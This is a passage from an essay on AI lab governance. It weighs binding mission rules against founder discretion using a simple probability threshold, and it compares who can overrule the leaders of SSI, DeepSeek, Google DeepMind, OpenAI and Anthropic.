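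The table makes formal constraints look slightly better than they are, because it compares them only on the weaknesses of founders. People can also evade these constraints without breaking them. Anthropic's trust, for example, had the right to elect a majority of the board but left a seat empty for months. Opponents can misuse the constraints too, because a legal duty to a mission gives them grounds to sue. OpenAI accused Musk of using its charitable purpose to attack a competitor.

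A constraint can also lock in the wrong goal. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable." Its founders later decided that publishing powerful models was dangerous, and Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share so much. The vague wording let them change course. If the certificate had required OpenAI to publish everything, those enforcing it would have had to uphold a policy the founders had come to think unsafe.

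Rules bind good founders as well as bad ones, so whether to have one depends on how far people trust the founder. Let q be the chance that a founder would use the freedom to depart from a rule well, G the gain to the mission if he does, and H the harm if he uses it badly. Freedom is better than the rule when q·G exceeds (1 − q)·H, or

q > H/(G + H)

If the harm would be four times as large as the gain, people should want a binding rule unless they are more than 80% confident that the founder will get the decision right. For a lab that could cause a catastrophe, the harm may be hundreds of times larger than the gain, in which case hardly anyone is trustworthy enough to go without a rule. For a decision such as when to publish a research paper, the two may be about equal, and a rule is then worthwhile only if the founder is more likely than not to get it wrong.

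The case for relying on a founder's intentions weakens as successors take over. Suppose people are 90% confident in Redwing's founder, and each change of leadership multiplies that confidence by 0.9. It falls to 81% with the first successor and about 73% with the second, which is below the 80% they need. They would do best to leave the founder and the first successor free and bind later leaders. Anthropic's founders adopted something like this for their own votes, which expire once too few of them remain.

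Most real constraints are softer than the all-or-nothing rules in this comparison. For example, a founder could be required to publish the reasons for breaking a promise, or to wait 30 days before breaking it. Either requirement would barely restrict a good founder and would give everyone else a chance to object. SSI and DeepSeek could each adopt one without revealing any research, although the Chinese government might object in DeepSeek's case.

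### Four questions for any lab

Mission statements sound much alike, so it helps to ask who can say no to a lab's leaders, what that person or body would know, what happens if the leaders ignore them, and what would remain in place after the founders leave.

| Lab | Who can say no? | What would they know? | What if leaders ignore them? | What survives the founders? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
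| SSI | Unclear; NVIDIA could withhold future support | NVIDIA has seen some of the research | SSI might lose money and chips | No published protection for the mission |
| DeepSeek | No other shareholder; the Chinese state in practice | Whatever Liang tells investors and officials demand | Regulators could block the listing | Liang's shares, under a new owner |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management and board | Almost everything | Alphabet can replace Hassabis | Principles that Google can rewrite |
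| OpenAI | The Foundation and its safety committee | A lot, partly because most of its directors also sit on the company's board | The Foundation can replace directors; attorneys general can sue | The Foundation's special shares and the state agreements |
| Anthropic | Directors chosen by the trust | What management and notice requirements tell them | They can dismiss the chief executive if they have a majority | The trust, unless those with the power to end it do so |

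The facts SSI has not disclosed about its governance matter more than those it has. Sutskever may hold a majority of the votes, or he may have signed agreements that let investors demand a product after a certain date. Either would be consistent with everything SSI has published. The company could settle the question by releasing its certificate of incorporation and a summary of its investors' rights, without revealing to competitors how its models work.

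Many people at Google DeepMind can block decisions, but their main job is to run a profitable company. DeepMind is also under a kind of founder control, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. If they shared Hassabis's earlier worries about corporate control of AI, they could give DeepMind a nonprofit structure. Whose intentions count depends on who holds the votes, and DeepMind's own founders have not held them since 2014.

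OpenAI and Anthropic do better on all four questions, but each has a weakness. Most of OpenAI's overseers also help to run the company, so they know it well but may be slow to object. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but have to rely on management for much of what they know. Neither company has yet shown how its overseers would handle a technical dispute in which the founders were confident and wrong.

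Anthropic may face a harder test after its founders have gone. Their special share would expire, and public shareholders would take over the general vote, which elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The trustees would then have to stand up to investors without the founders who created the trust, and the company's new leaders might never have believed in it.
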